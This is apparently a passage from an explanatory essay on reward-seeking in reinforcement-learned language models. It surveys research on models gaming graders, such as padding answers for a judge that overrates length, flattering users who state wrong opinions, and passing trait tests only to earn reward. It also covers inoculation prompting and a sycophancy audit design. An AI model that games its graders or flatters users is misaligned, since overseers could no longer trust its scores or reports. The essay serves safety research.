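The general strategy, reward-seeking, may start out very rare, which gives the local tricks an early advantage. *Physics of RL*, a post about a toy mathematical model, finds that enough variety can overcome this. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each time the starting probability of reward-seeking drops tenfold, variety must grow by a roughly constant factor to compensate.

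This argument applies to both programs and learned judges, but a learned judge may offer an easier strategy. If one judge scores every task and overrates long answers, the policy can learn to raise its score on all of them by writing more, without any concept of a grader. Doing the job well also raises the score on every task when the grader is accurate. Training on varied tasks therefore favors reward-seeking over honest effort only to the extent that graders make mistakes, or that guessing what they reward is easier to learn than doing the job well.

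### How far the trend goes

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow, because developers are using more reinforcement learning and models are becoming more aware of their situation. They doubt ordinary training can remove it. A model that correctly guesses what the grader will score highly earns full reward, so training has nothing to penalize.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motivations that would do well in training, and calls it far from certain that any of them will arise. One reason they might not is inoculation prompting, in which developers change the instructions during training to permit the behavior the grader mistakenly rewards, so that the model can earn the reward while following instructions. Højmark and colleagues agree that this helps, but cite evidence that bad behavior can still carry over to other situations.

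The o3 result did not appear in a second model family, Olmo 3. The course project *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with this open model, whose developers published versions from before and after training with verifiable rewards. The negative result is evidence against a universal trend, but not strong evidence, because Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work and warn that a null result on a new model may only mean that the documents failed.

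Reinforcement learning might also spread good behavior beyond the training tasks. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues study this by training models on realistic situations in fields such as health and education, to encourage traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. A reward-seeking model could also score well on tests of those traits. Repeating the contrasting-documents experiment on these models would help show whether they have the traits or are seeking reward. Using documents about an AI judge instead of a code grader would also test the kind of grader that amortized judgment relies on.

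The invented team can't train dozens of copies of its policy, but it can test for flattery, the fault that OpenAI missed. It could write 300 questions with known answers, each in a neutral version and a version in which the user states a wrong opinion. If the policy answers the neutral version correctly but endorses the user's mistake in the other, it is flattering the user. The team can check the responses against an answer key, so the test needs no new preference labels. The team should also draw its audit sample from ordinary outputs after the policy has written them, so that nothing in the prompt reveals the audit.
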